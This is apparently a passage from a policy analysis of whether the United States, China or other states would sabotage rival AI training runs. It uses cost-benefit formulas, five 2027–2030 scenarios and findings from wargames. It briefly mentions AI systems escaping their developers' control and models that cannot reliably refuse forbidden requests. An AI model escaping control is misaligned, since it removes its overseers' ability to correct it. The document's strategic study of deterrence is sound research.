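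Whether stronger security leads to violence depends on how frightened the rival is. Suppose a cyberattack has a 50 per cent chance of success and an expected cost of 3, as in the earlier example, while a missile strike has an 80 per cent chance and a cost of 12. Either would remove the same danger if it worked. Stronger security then cuts the cyberattack's chance of success to 10 per cent.

| Value of the danger removed | Best choice with weak security | Best choice with strong security |
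|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | No attack | No attack |
| 6 to 15 | Cyberattack | No attack |
| 15 to 30 | Cyberattack | Missile strike |
| Above 30 | Missile strike | Missile strike |

The earlier example, with a value of 10, falls in the second row, where security prevents an attack altogether. Stronger security leads to violence only in the third row, where the rival is frightened enough to use force but would still prefer a milder method. Given the risk of nuclear war, the real cost of a strike on American or Chinese territory is probably much higher than 12, so only an extremely frightened government would find one worthwhile.

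Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might therefore recommend that developers stop short of the SL5 standard, so that rivals can watch their projects and disrupt them without bombs. Such a supporter might also recommend building data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Remote data centres might cost more, but they have few drawbacks for safety. Stopping short of SL5 is much harder to justify, because a developer can't leave an opening for one careful rival without leaving it for criminals, North Korea and anyone else who wants the weights.

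### Other ways to change an attacker's calculation

Under the earlier test, a government attacks when $s \times r \times q \times L > C$. In the worked example, the left side was 5 and $C$ was 3. The table shows how much each term would have to change on its own before the government would no longer attack.

| Approach | What it mainly changes | Attack stops paying when |
|---|---|---|
| Showing restraint | Loss expected from a rival's lead ($L$) | It falls from 100 to 60 |
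| Resilience | Chance that an attack works ($s$), or share of the danger it removes ($r$) | Either falls from 50% to 30% |
| Verified limits on AI | Chance of a decisive lead ($q$) | It falls from 20% to 12% |
| Declared retaliation | Cost to the attacker ($C$) | It rises from 3 to 5 |

In practice a government could combine these approaches, and then each part would need to change less.

### Restraint

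Mazarr recommends that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and that Washington show restraint in how it uses new AI capabilities. His plan, Resilient Equilibrium, also includes better intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, resilience. He believes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single advance will let one state dominate the rest. If he is right, there is time for such measures to work. He admits that leaders might believe otherwise and act on it, but he cites reports that Chinese experts do not currently see a moment of decisive defeat approaching.

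Patell and Guest examine how a leader could make a promise of restraint believable. Spending money is not enough to show good intentions. Suppose avoiding an attack is worth 10 to a leader that plans to stay peaceful and 50 to one that plans to dominate others later. The second would pay any price the first would, so the rival can't tell from the payment which kind of leader it faces.

A better signal would hurt the leader only if it broke its promise. A president could make the promise in public, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary when doing so benefited the United States, and foreign governments might have lost the power to punish it. Patell and Guest also suggest placing assets in escrow, which the United States would forfeit if it endangered another state's survival. Escrow would still face the power shift problem described earlier,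 and states have little experience with it.

The United States could also try to limit what its AI can do. Developers publish model specifications, which set out how a model should behave, and these could require models to respect other countries' sovereignty. But developers can't yet make models reliably refuse forbidden requests, and a government that controlled a model could have it retrained. Even a model that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that its owner could turn into weapons.

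Patell and Guest still think a combination of such measures might be enough, because a rival only needs enough reassurance to fear the leader less than it fears a war. In the worked example, the measures would have to lower the rival's expected loss by 40 per cent, which is a lot, but far less than removing it entirely. Reassurance is also likely to work better if it begins early, before China's government is convinced that it faces a decisive defeat.

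### Resilience

Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy recommends resilience and defences to ensure that the United States can survive the transition to AGI whichever course it takes. It does not aim to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr adds that the country should keep the ability to retaliate after an attack, which would restore the part of nuclear deterrence that MAIM leaves out.

Resilience can conflict with reassurance, though. Mazarr wants both to reassure China and to hide and disperse parts of the American AI industry, but if China can't find the data centres, it may assume the worst about what is in them. Backup sites and spare transformers would be less alarming than secret facilities because they help a country recover from an attack without concealing what it is building.

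### Verification

Two governments could agree to limit the most dangerous AI development and check that both comply. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such an agreement would change the structure of the race. In their version, two states get 5 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They intend the numbers to show only the order of preference, but one can use them to calculate how much trust cooperation needs. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability $p$, holding back is the better choice when

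$$5p > 3p + (1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

In Root's game of mutual sabotage, no amount of confidence in a single round would make holding back the better choice. The difference comes from the assumption that winning a race is worth less than avoiding it, because the winner could also lose control of its AI. A government that doesn't share this assumption would still race.

According to Patell and Guest, inspectors would have to establish that the AI systems a state has declared stay within the agreed limits, and that the state is not hiding other powerful systems. The second is harder, since inspectors would need to account for large amounts of computing power across a whole country. They would also have to do so without learning secrets that would help their own developers.

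Devices built into AI chips might one day enforce limits on how people use the chips. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take "several years" to develop. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest simpler steps, such as confirming where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. They think states would agree to inspections only because of the threat of sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might allow more time for cooperation, but they warn that the hostility it creates could destroy the chance of cooperating. They are undecided on whether to pursue deterrence.

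### Declared retaliation

Governments could announce how they would respond to an attack on AI infrastructure. A national deterrence strategy came first for importance in the ranking by Gekker and colleagues, but their experts did not rate it among the six most cost-effective measures. Wildeford and Delaney describe a tougher approach in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation, strengthens its defences and conceals its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear agreements about red lines.

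The earlier formula for an attacker's cost shows why such a declaration would work better against open attacks than hidden ones. With ordinary reprisals worth 4, an attack with a benefit of 5 was worthwhile if the chance of identification was below 44 per cent. If a declaration raised the expected reprisals to 14, that limit would fall to 21 per cent. Stopping a run with a 30 per cent chance of identification would then no longer be worthwhile. But an integrity attack with a 10 per cent chance would still be worthwhile, at a cost of 2.9, so the declaration might encourage attackers to corrupt training runs instead of stopping them.

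A declaration could also push the government that made it to retaliate on weak evidence. If a training run failed and officials blamed China, they might feel obliged to respond to protect their credibility. A promise of a serious, unspecified response would deter somewhat less but leave time to investigate.

### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026 the United States and China announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. A government could use the channel to ask about a suspicious failure before retaliating, or to warn its rival that an AI system has escaped control. In the dialogue, the two governments could also discuss which AI projects they find most threatening, as Hendrycks and Khoja want. The announcement does not show that they will discuss any of this, and to do so both would have to admit weaknesses they normally keep secret.

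Patell and Guest warn that private assurances are weak evidence of intent, since a government that plans to dominate others can make them as easily as one that doesn't. They see more value in regular contact, which lets each side notice changes in the other's intentions and learn whether its own assurances are working. Diplomats also need an established relationship before they can negotiate inspections or other measures that require real sacrifices.

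A channel that prevents accidental wars could also weaken deterrence, because attackers are deterred partly by the fear that being identified will lead to war. If a channel halved that risk, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the attack with a benefit of 5 would be worthwhile up to a 62 per cent chance of identification, compared with 44 per cent before. Avoiding an accidental war is worth far more than this small loss of deterrence, but because of that loss the two governments would also need to use their talks to reduce the fear that makes an attack attractive.

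## In which near-future scenarios would motive and capacity coincide?

Several states could probably already disrupt a frontier training run, but few have a strong reason to. Both facts could change between 2027 and 2030, depending on how fast AI improves, who leads, and whether the United States and China are at peace. The table compares five scenarios for those years, using the variables from the earlier test. Under that test, an attack is worthwhile when $s \times r \times q \times L > C$, where $s$ is the chance that the attack works, $r$ is the share of the danger that the delay removes, $q$ is the chance that the rival gains a decisive lead, $L$ is the loss that would follow, and $C$ is the attacker's expected cost.

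| Scenario | Likely attacker and target | What moves in the test | Would cyber means suffice? | What outsiders might see first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual progress, rivals close together | Either country, but probably neither | $r$ is fairly high, $q$ is low | Yes, for a delay that gains little | More copying, spying and trade restrictions |
| One country automates most of its AI research | The follower against the leader, or the leader against the follower | $q$ rises; $s$ falls for the follower and rises for the leader | For the leader, perhaps; for the follower, only with access it already has | The best models kept from the public, closer government control of developers |
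| Crisis or war over Taiwan | China and the United States against each other, mostly on military and transport targets | $C$ rises in a crisis and falls once fighting starts | Often, but missiles also become an option | Military exercises, intrusions at ports and utilities |
| Agreed limit on training, suspected cheating | The suspicious party against the suspected project | $q$ depends on intelligence, $r$ rises, a broken agreement adds to $C$ | Only if the attacker can find and reach a hidden site | Refused inspections, unexplained chip purchases or power use |
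| A state with little AI wants to slow everyone | Russia or a similar state against several developers | $s$ rises, $r$ stays low | Seldom | Very little, perhaps theft or extortion |

### Gradual progress in a close race

In July 2026 the American congressman Michael McCaul said that China was three to five months behind the United States, according to Defense One (2026). If he is right and the gap holds, a 40-day delay would use up between a quarter and nearly half of the American lead. An attack could therefore change which country finishes the next model first. It would do less for the attacker's security, because a few months' lead is unlikely to be decisive while progress is gradual. If $s$ and $r$ are both 50 per cent, $L$ is 100 and the chance of a decisive lead is 3 per cent, the attack is worth 0.75, less than the 3 the attacker would lose by it.

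The follower can also copy the leader's models, and the leader can restrict the follower's chip supply. Both would probably keep spying and preparing access for later.

Sarah Kreps, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the danger comes largely from the long, ambiguous period before AGI, so faster development could make relations more stable by shortening that period. In the example above, an attack becomes worthwhile when a government puts the chance of a decisive lead at 12 per cent, and years of ambiguity give officials many chances to overestimate it. But Burdette and Demelash found that leaders are most tempted to attack when they expect power to shift rapidly. Faster development also leaves less time to correct mistakes, so a slow race still looks safer on balance.

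It may not be obvious when the slow race has ended. CNAS divides the rivalry into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, only one has it, and both have it. It warns that these phases might blur if the arrival of AGI is neither discrete nor observable.

### One country automates its AI research

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast written as a story. In January 2027, the leading American AI company's newest model triples the speed of the company's research on better training methods. In February, China steals the model's weights. The American president orders cyberattacks on the leading Chinese developer in retaliation, but China has already moved much of its computing power into a guarded zone with no outside connections. The attacks do no serious immediate damage, and both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

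In the fictional scenario AI 2027, China is behind in AI and steals the weights of a leading US model, and the United States responds with cyberattacks on China's AI project. The theft gives the United States a plausible motive, because it turns a comfortable lead into one it might soon lose. The attacks fail, but that is only weak evidence that real ones would, since the outcome was invented.

Other exercises have produced attacks in the opposite direction. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which players play as technology companies and governments, such as those of the United States and China. Governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers reported growing concern about this.

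RAND's Two Moonshots exercise suggests how divided Washington might be. It begins with a Chinese crash programme to build AGI. In the second turn, an American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it calls AGI and asks the government for direct support. Players had to judge whether the claim was true and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American progress, while those who put safety first were willing to trade some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

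The more aggressive recommendations would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. That could be dangerous in a real crisis, because somebody following those procedures might notice that the intelligence is wrong.

In its Cyber Surprise exercise, which it ran six times, RAND gave China, rather than the United States, a lead in AI for hacking. If the United States were behind, it would have a strong reason to slow Chinese training, but it would also have more to fear from retaliation, because China could use its lead against American networks.

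### How near is a runaway lead?

In early 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded the story's predictions for 2025. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most of the predictions without numbers were on track. At that pace, a theft that the story places 22 months after its publication would come after about 34 months, in February 2028.

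A more direct measure of the distance is how much AI research AI already does. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

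Sceptics look at the results of the research. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, without a clear acceleration. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

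The companies and the sceptics could both be right. Suppose that AI does a share $f$ of the work $k$ times as fast as people did, while the rest takes as long as before. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

$$v = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

If AI does 26 per cent of the work ($f$) at ten times human speed ($k = 10$), research goes only 1.3 times as fast, a change that would hardly show in a yearly index. To triple the pace, AI would have to do 74 per cent of the work at that speed. Tripling matters because, in the earlier example, a government that copied its rival with a four-month delay lost confidence in copying once $v$ passed 3.

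Anthropic's percentage isn't quite the same as $f$, since it doesn't measure how many hours people would have needed. AI also can't do much to shorten the time experiments spend running on chips. But AI could raise $v$ by doing useful work that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

On these figures, no company appeared to have a runaway lead by the autumn of 2026. But the rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is too fast to assume that such a lead is many years away. The 2,778 experts who answered a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and forecasts have moved considerably earlier since then. More than half of the experts also thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most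 tasks.

A rival government would have worse information than the public had in September. A company that really was moving far ahead of its competitors might stop publishing such figures, and its government might ask it to.

### A crisis or war over Taiwan

On 21 July 2026, members of two US House committees took part in a game simulating a Taiwan crisis in the summer of 2027. The Washington think tank CSIS ran the game, and its *Red Kraken* describes how an AI agent played Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side had a limited number of tokens to spread over ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports, railways and airports, and the other five involved newer weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and the AI that plans cargo movements.

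The agent first disrupted West Coast ports for roughly three to five days. It then targeted the ports again, along with the software and services that connect shipping companies with their customers, including the government. In its last move, it shifted from stopping systems to corrupting the decisions people based on them, by attacking the training data and inputs of logistics software that uses AI.

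Frontier training was not one of the ten targets, so we can't tell from the game whether Beijing would have chosen it. But Beijing's aim was to delay American forces while Washington decided whether to fight, and spoiling a model due in three months would not delay them. A state at war would have a reason to attack AI training if it expected the war to last long enough for the next models to matter.

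A crisis and a war affect the attacker's cost in opposite ways. The table calculates this cost using the earlier formula. The first row uses the earlier values, with a 50 per cent chance of identification, and the other rows change only the terms shown.

| Situation | Reprisals ($R$) | Added chance of war ($e$) | Cost of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 4 | 1% | 5.5 |
| Acute crisis | 4 | 5% | 15.5 |
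| War already under way | 1 | 0% | 1.5 |

An attack worth 5 would therefore make sense only after fighting had begun. Even then, the figure of 1.5 does not include the risk that an attack on American or Chinese territory would turn a limited war into a nuclear one. For that reason, a government that hoped to keep the fighting near Taiwan might not attack the other side's AI developers.

The same hackers would also have more urgent work. Access to a port or a military supplier loses most of its value if a state does not use it in the first days of a war, while the state could probably still attack a training run a month later.

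The war could slow AI by itself. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips, and a blockade or damage to its chip factories would limit new data centres in many countries. Existing data centres would keep running, so the country with more chips installed would have an advantage, and its enemy would have more reason to attack them. The strikes on data centres in the Gulf and Russia showed that a state at war can do this without relying on hackers.

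Outsiders would probably be able to tell from military movements that the crisis was coming. They could easily misread the digital evidence, because an intruder in an electricity company's network might be preparing to delay troops, to cut power to a data centre, or both.

### An agreed limit and a suspected cheat

In one scenario, the United States and China agree to limit large training runs, and one then suspects the other of conducting a run in secret. No such agreement exists, and the dialogue announced in September 2026 is far from producing one, so this would probably happen at the end of the decade, if at all. In the board game that Axios describes, players often reached international agreements and then struggled to keep them.

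An agreement makes sabotage more effective against a party that breaks it. A developer that loses one data centre can normally move its training run to another, but a party training in secret can't easily move its run to a site that inspectors are watching. Sabotage would therefore delay it for longer, so $r$ is higher.

Attacking an innocent rival could destroy the agreement, though. In one hypothetical case, a government puts the chance that its rival is cheating at 10 per cent. As in the earlier example, its spies detect 80 per cent of violations and raise false alarms 10 per cent of the time. The government gains 5 from stopping a real violation, loses 3 by attacking, and loses another 4 if the rival is innocent.

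| Evidence | Chance of cheating | Expected benefit of attack | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 47% | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| Two independent alarms | 88% | 4.4 | 3.5 |

The government should hold back after one alarm, but an attack would be worthwhile after two. Whether the alarms are independent matters a great deal, since two agencies may be relying on the same informant. Inspections would help by providing a separate source. CNAS recommends that Washington find a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. Rendall and colleagues note that AI could itself help monitor arms control.

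Cyber sabotage might be impossible even when the evidence is good. A country hiding a data centre would have good reason to disconnect it from outside networks, and satellite pictures of a building and its power lines don't give anyone access to its computers. The accuser might then consider a physical strike, but publishing its evidence, demanding an inspection or restarting its own training would all be less risky. The owner of a secret project may also not want to complain publicly about an attack, which lowers $C$ a little.

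The first signs would probably be diplomatic, such as arguments over access to a particular site. Governments could also look for chips that have disappeared from the records. Outsiders still couldn't tell from these signs whether the accuser was preparing sabotage, because an intrusion to check for cheating may look just like one meant to stop it.

### A state that wants to slow everyone

A country with no prospect of leading in AI might prefer that nobody got far ahead. Russia is the most likely candidate, since it has skilled hackers and little frontier AI. But slowing one developer helps the others. If four developers are close together and the attacker has an independent 50 per cent chance of delaying each, its chance of delaying all four is only about 6 per cent. Attacking a weakness they share would improve its chances, but weaknesses common to the United States and China are becoming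 less likely as the two countries reduce their dependence on each other's technology.

A state with no important training runs of its own would lose little if its victims replied in kind, but other reprisals could hurt it badly. Russia and North Korea depend heavily on trade with China, and neither could expect Beijing to ignore an attack on a leading Chinese company. Either would be more likely to attack only American developers, which would help China catch up and leave the attacker more dependent on it.

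AI is making the technical part of an attack easier. In an earlier RAND study of people using AI for hacking tasks, participants gained no statistically significant advantage from it and almost never solved the harder tasks. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that AI available by April 2026 had made offensive abilities much more widely accessible, even to people without special expertise. But disrupting a defended AI developer is still much harder than solving test problems.

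The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that AI agents work much faster than human teams but are almost sure to alert the victim, so they may make an attacker less likely to achieve a specific aim against a chosen target. A person can guide the agents and correct their mistakes, but the attack then loses much of its speed. A newcomer with good AI and few experienced hackers would therefore find it easier to cause a brief outage than to corrupt a training run.

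Outsiders would have almost no warning, because a small state's preparations would look much like those of the criminals and spies who also break into AI developers. After an attack, American officials might suspect China first, which makes this scenario more dangerous than its low chance of success suggests.

### The timing problem

A cyberattack by a state that is behind in AI may be most likely to succeed before that state has a strong reason to launch it. In late 2026 the leading American developers reportedly had defences at or just below SL3, which a capable state could probably defeat. But China does not appear to be racing for superintelligence, according to Rendall and colleagues, and it benefits from copying American models. By the time China felt seriously threatened, the American developers might have fixed the weaknesses in their defences.

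The earlier numbers can show how much this matters. Suppose that a follower starts with a 50 per cent chance of a successful attack and puts $q$, the chance that its rival will gain a decisive lead, at 5 per cent. Suppose also that a delay removes half the danger, $L$ is 100 and $C$ is 3. The attack is then worth 1.25, which is less than $C$, so it is not worthwhile. Now suppose that the follower's estimate of $q$ doubles every four months, up to 100 per cent.

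If defences stay the same, the attack starts to pay after about 5 months and continues to pay. If better defences halve the attacker's chance of success every six months, the value after $t$ months is

$$1.25 \times 2^{\,t/4} \times 2^{-t/6} = 1.25 \times 2^{\,t/12}$$

until $q$ reaches its maximum. The attack then starts to pay only after about 15 months, when the chance of success has fallen below 9 per cent, and stops paying after about 18 months. The follower has a window of roughly three months, and to use it, it has to be about 70 per cent sure that the rival will gain a decisive lead. If its fear doubled every six months or more slowly, the window would never open.

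Attacking early to avoid the problem would probably gain the follower very little. A delay of a few weeks in 2027 may not matter by 2029, and the attack would reveal access that the follower might need later. While the danger still seems remote, copying and prepositioning are better uses of that access. The leader's security team might find the intruder before the follower is ready to act, but attacking immediately would lose the access too.

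The Irregular Warfare Initiative expects AI to create opportunities for attackers in the short term and to favour defenders in the long term, which would close the window much as in the example. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, however, Sulmeyer (2026) identifies three characteristics that have confined most cyber operations to tactical uses, and thinks AI is likely to reshape all three, though not equally. Hackers may therefore achieve more in 2029 than the record suggests, even if fewer of their attempts succeed.

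The leader's motive and capacity, by contrast, can grow together. As its AI improves, it gets better at breaking into the follower's systems, and its lead becomes more worth protecting. This is the strongest reason to take American sabotage of Chinese AI as seriously as Chinese sabotage of American AI. However, a leader that is far ahead and getting further ahead has little need to attack. The danger is greatest if it fears that it is about to lose its lead, for instance because its model weights have been stolen or the follower has begun to automate its own research.

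Neither side can know in advance how long a window will last. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to keep its long-term options open whichever course AI takes. Backup sites and protected checkpoints fit that aim because they lower the value of an attack in every scenario, without requiring anyone to guess when a rival will become afraid.

### What exercises can and cannot show

Exercises are good at revealing questions that officials haven't prepared for. In Two Moonshots, the players found that they needed a quick way to check a company's claim to have built AGI. In Robot Insurgency, another exercise that RAND ran four times, players acted as the president's top security advisers and had to recommend a response to an AI crisis. Their recommendations depended on whom they blamed. Whatever a government thinks of these scenarios, it could start now to improve its ability to check AGI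 claims and identify who is responsible for an AI crisis.

Exercises can't give the probability of an attack. RAND ran Two Moonshots only six times, and even if six groups had all rejected some course of action, the share of similar groups that would choose it could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/6} \approx 39\%$$

at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. For four runs the limit is 53 per cent. The people who design a game also decide what can happen in it. RAND's Breakwater game is about instability between the United States and China, so it has to assume a good deal of the tension whose likelihood a forecaster would want to know.

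The greatest gap in these games is how Beijing would act. The CSIS agent learned from Chinese operations that outsiders have documented, so it would tend to repeat China's past choices. None of those known operations involved sabotaging an AI developer. The agent also has no access to Chinese leaders' private beliefs about superintelligence, which would largely determine $q$ and $L$. Chinese officials could play their own side in a joint exercise, but both they and the American players would have good reasons to hide what they would really do.
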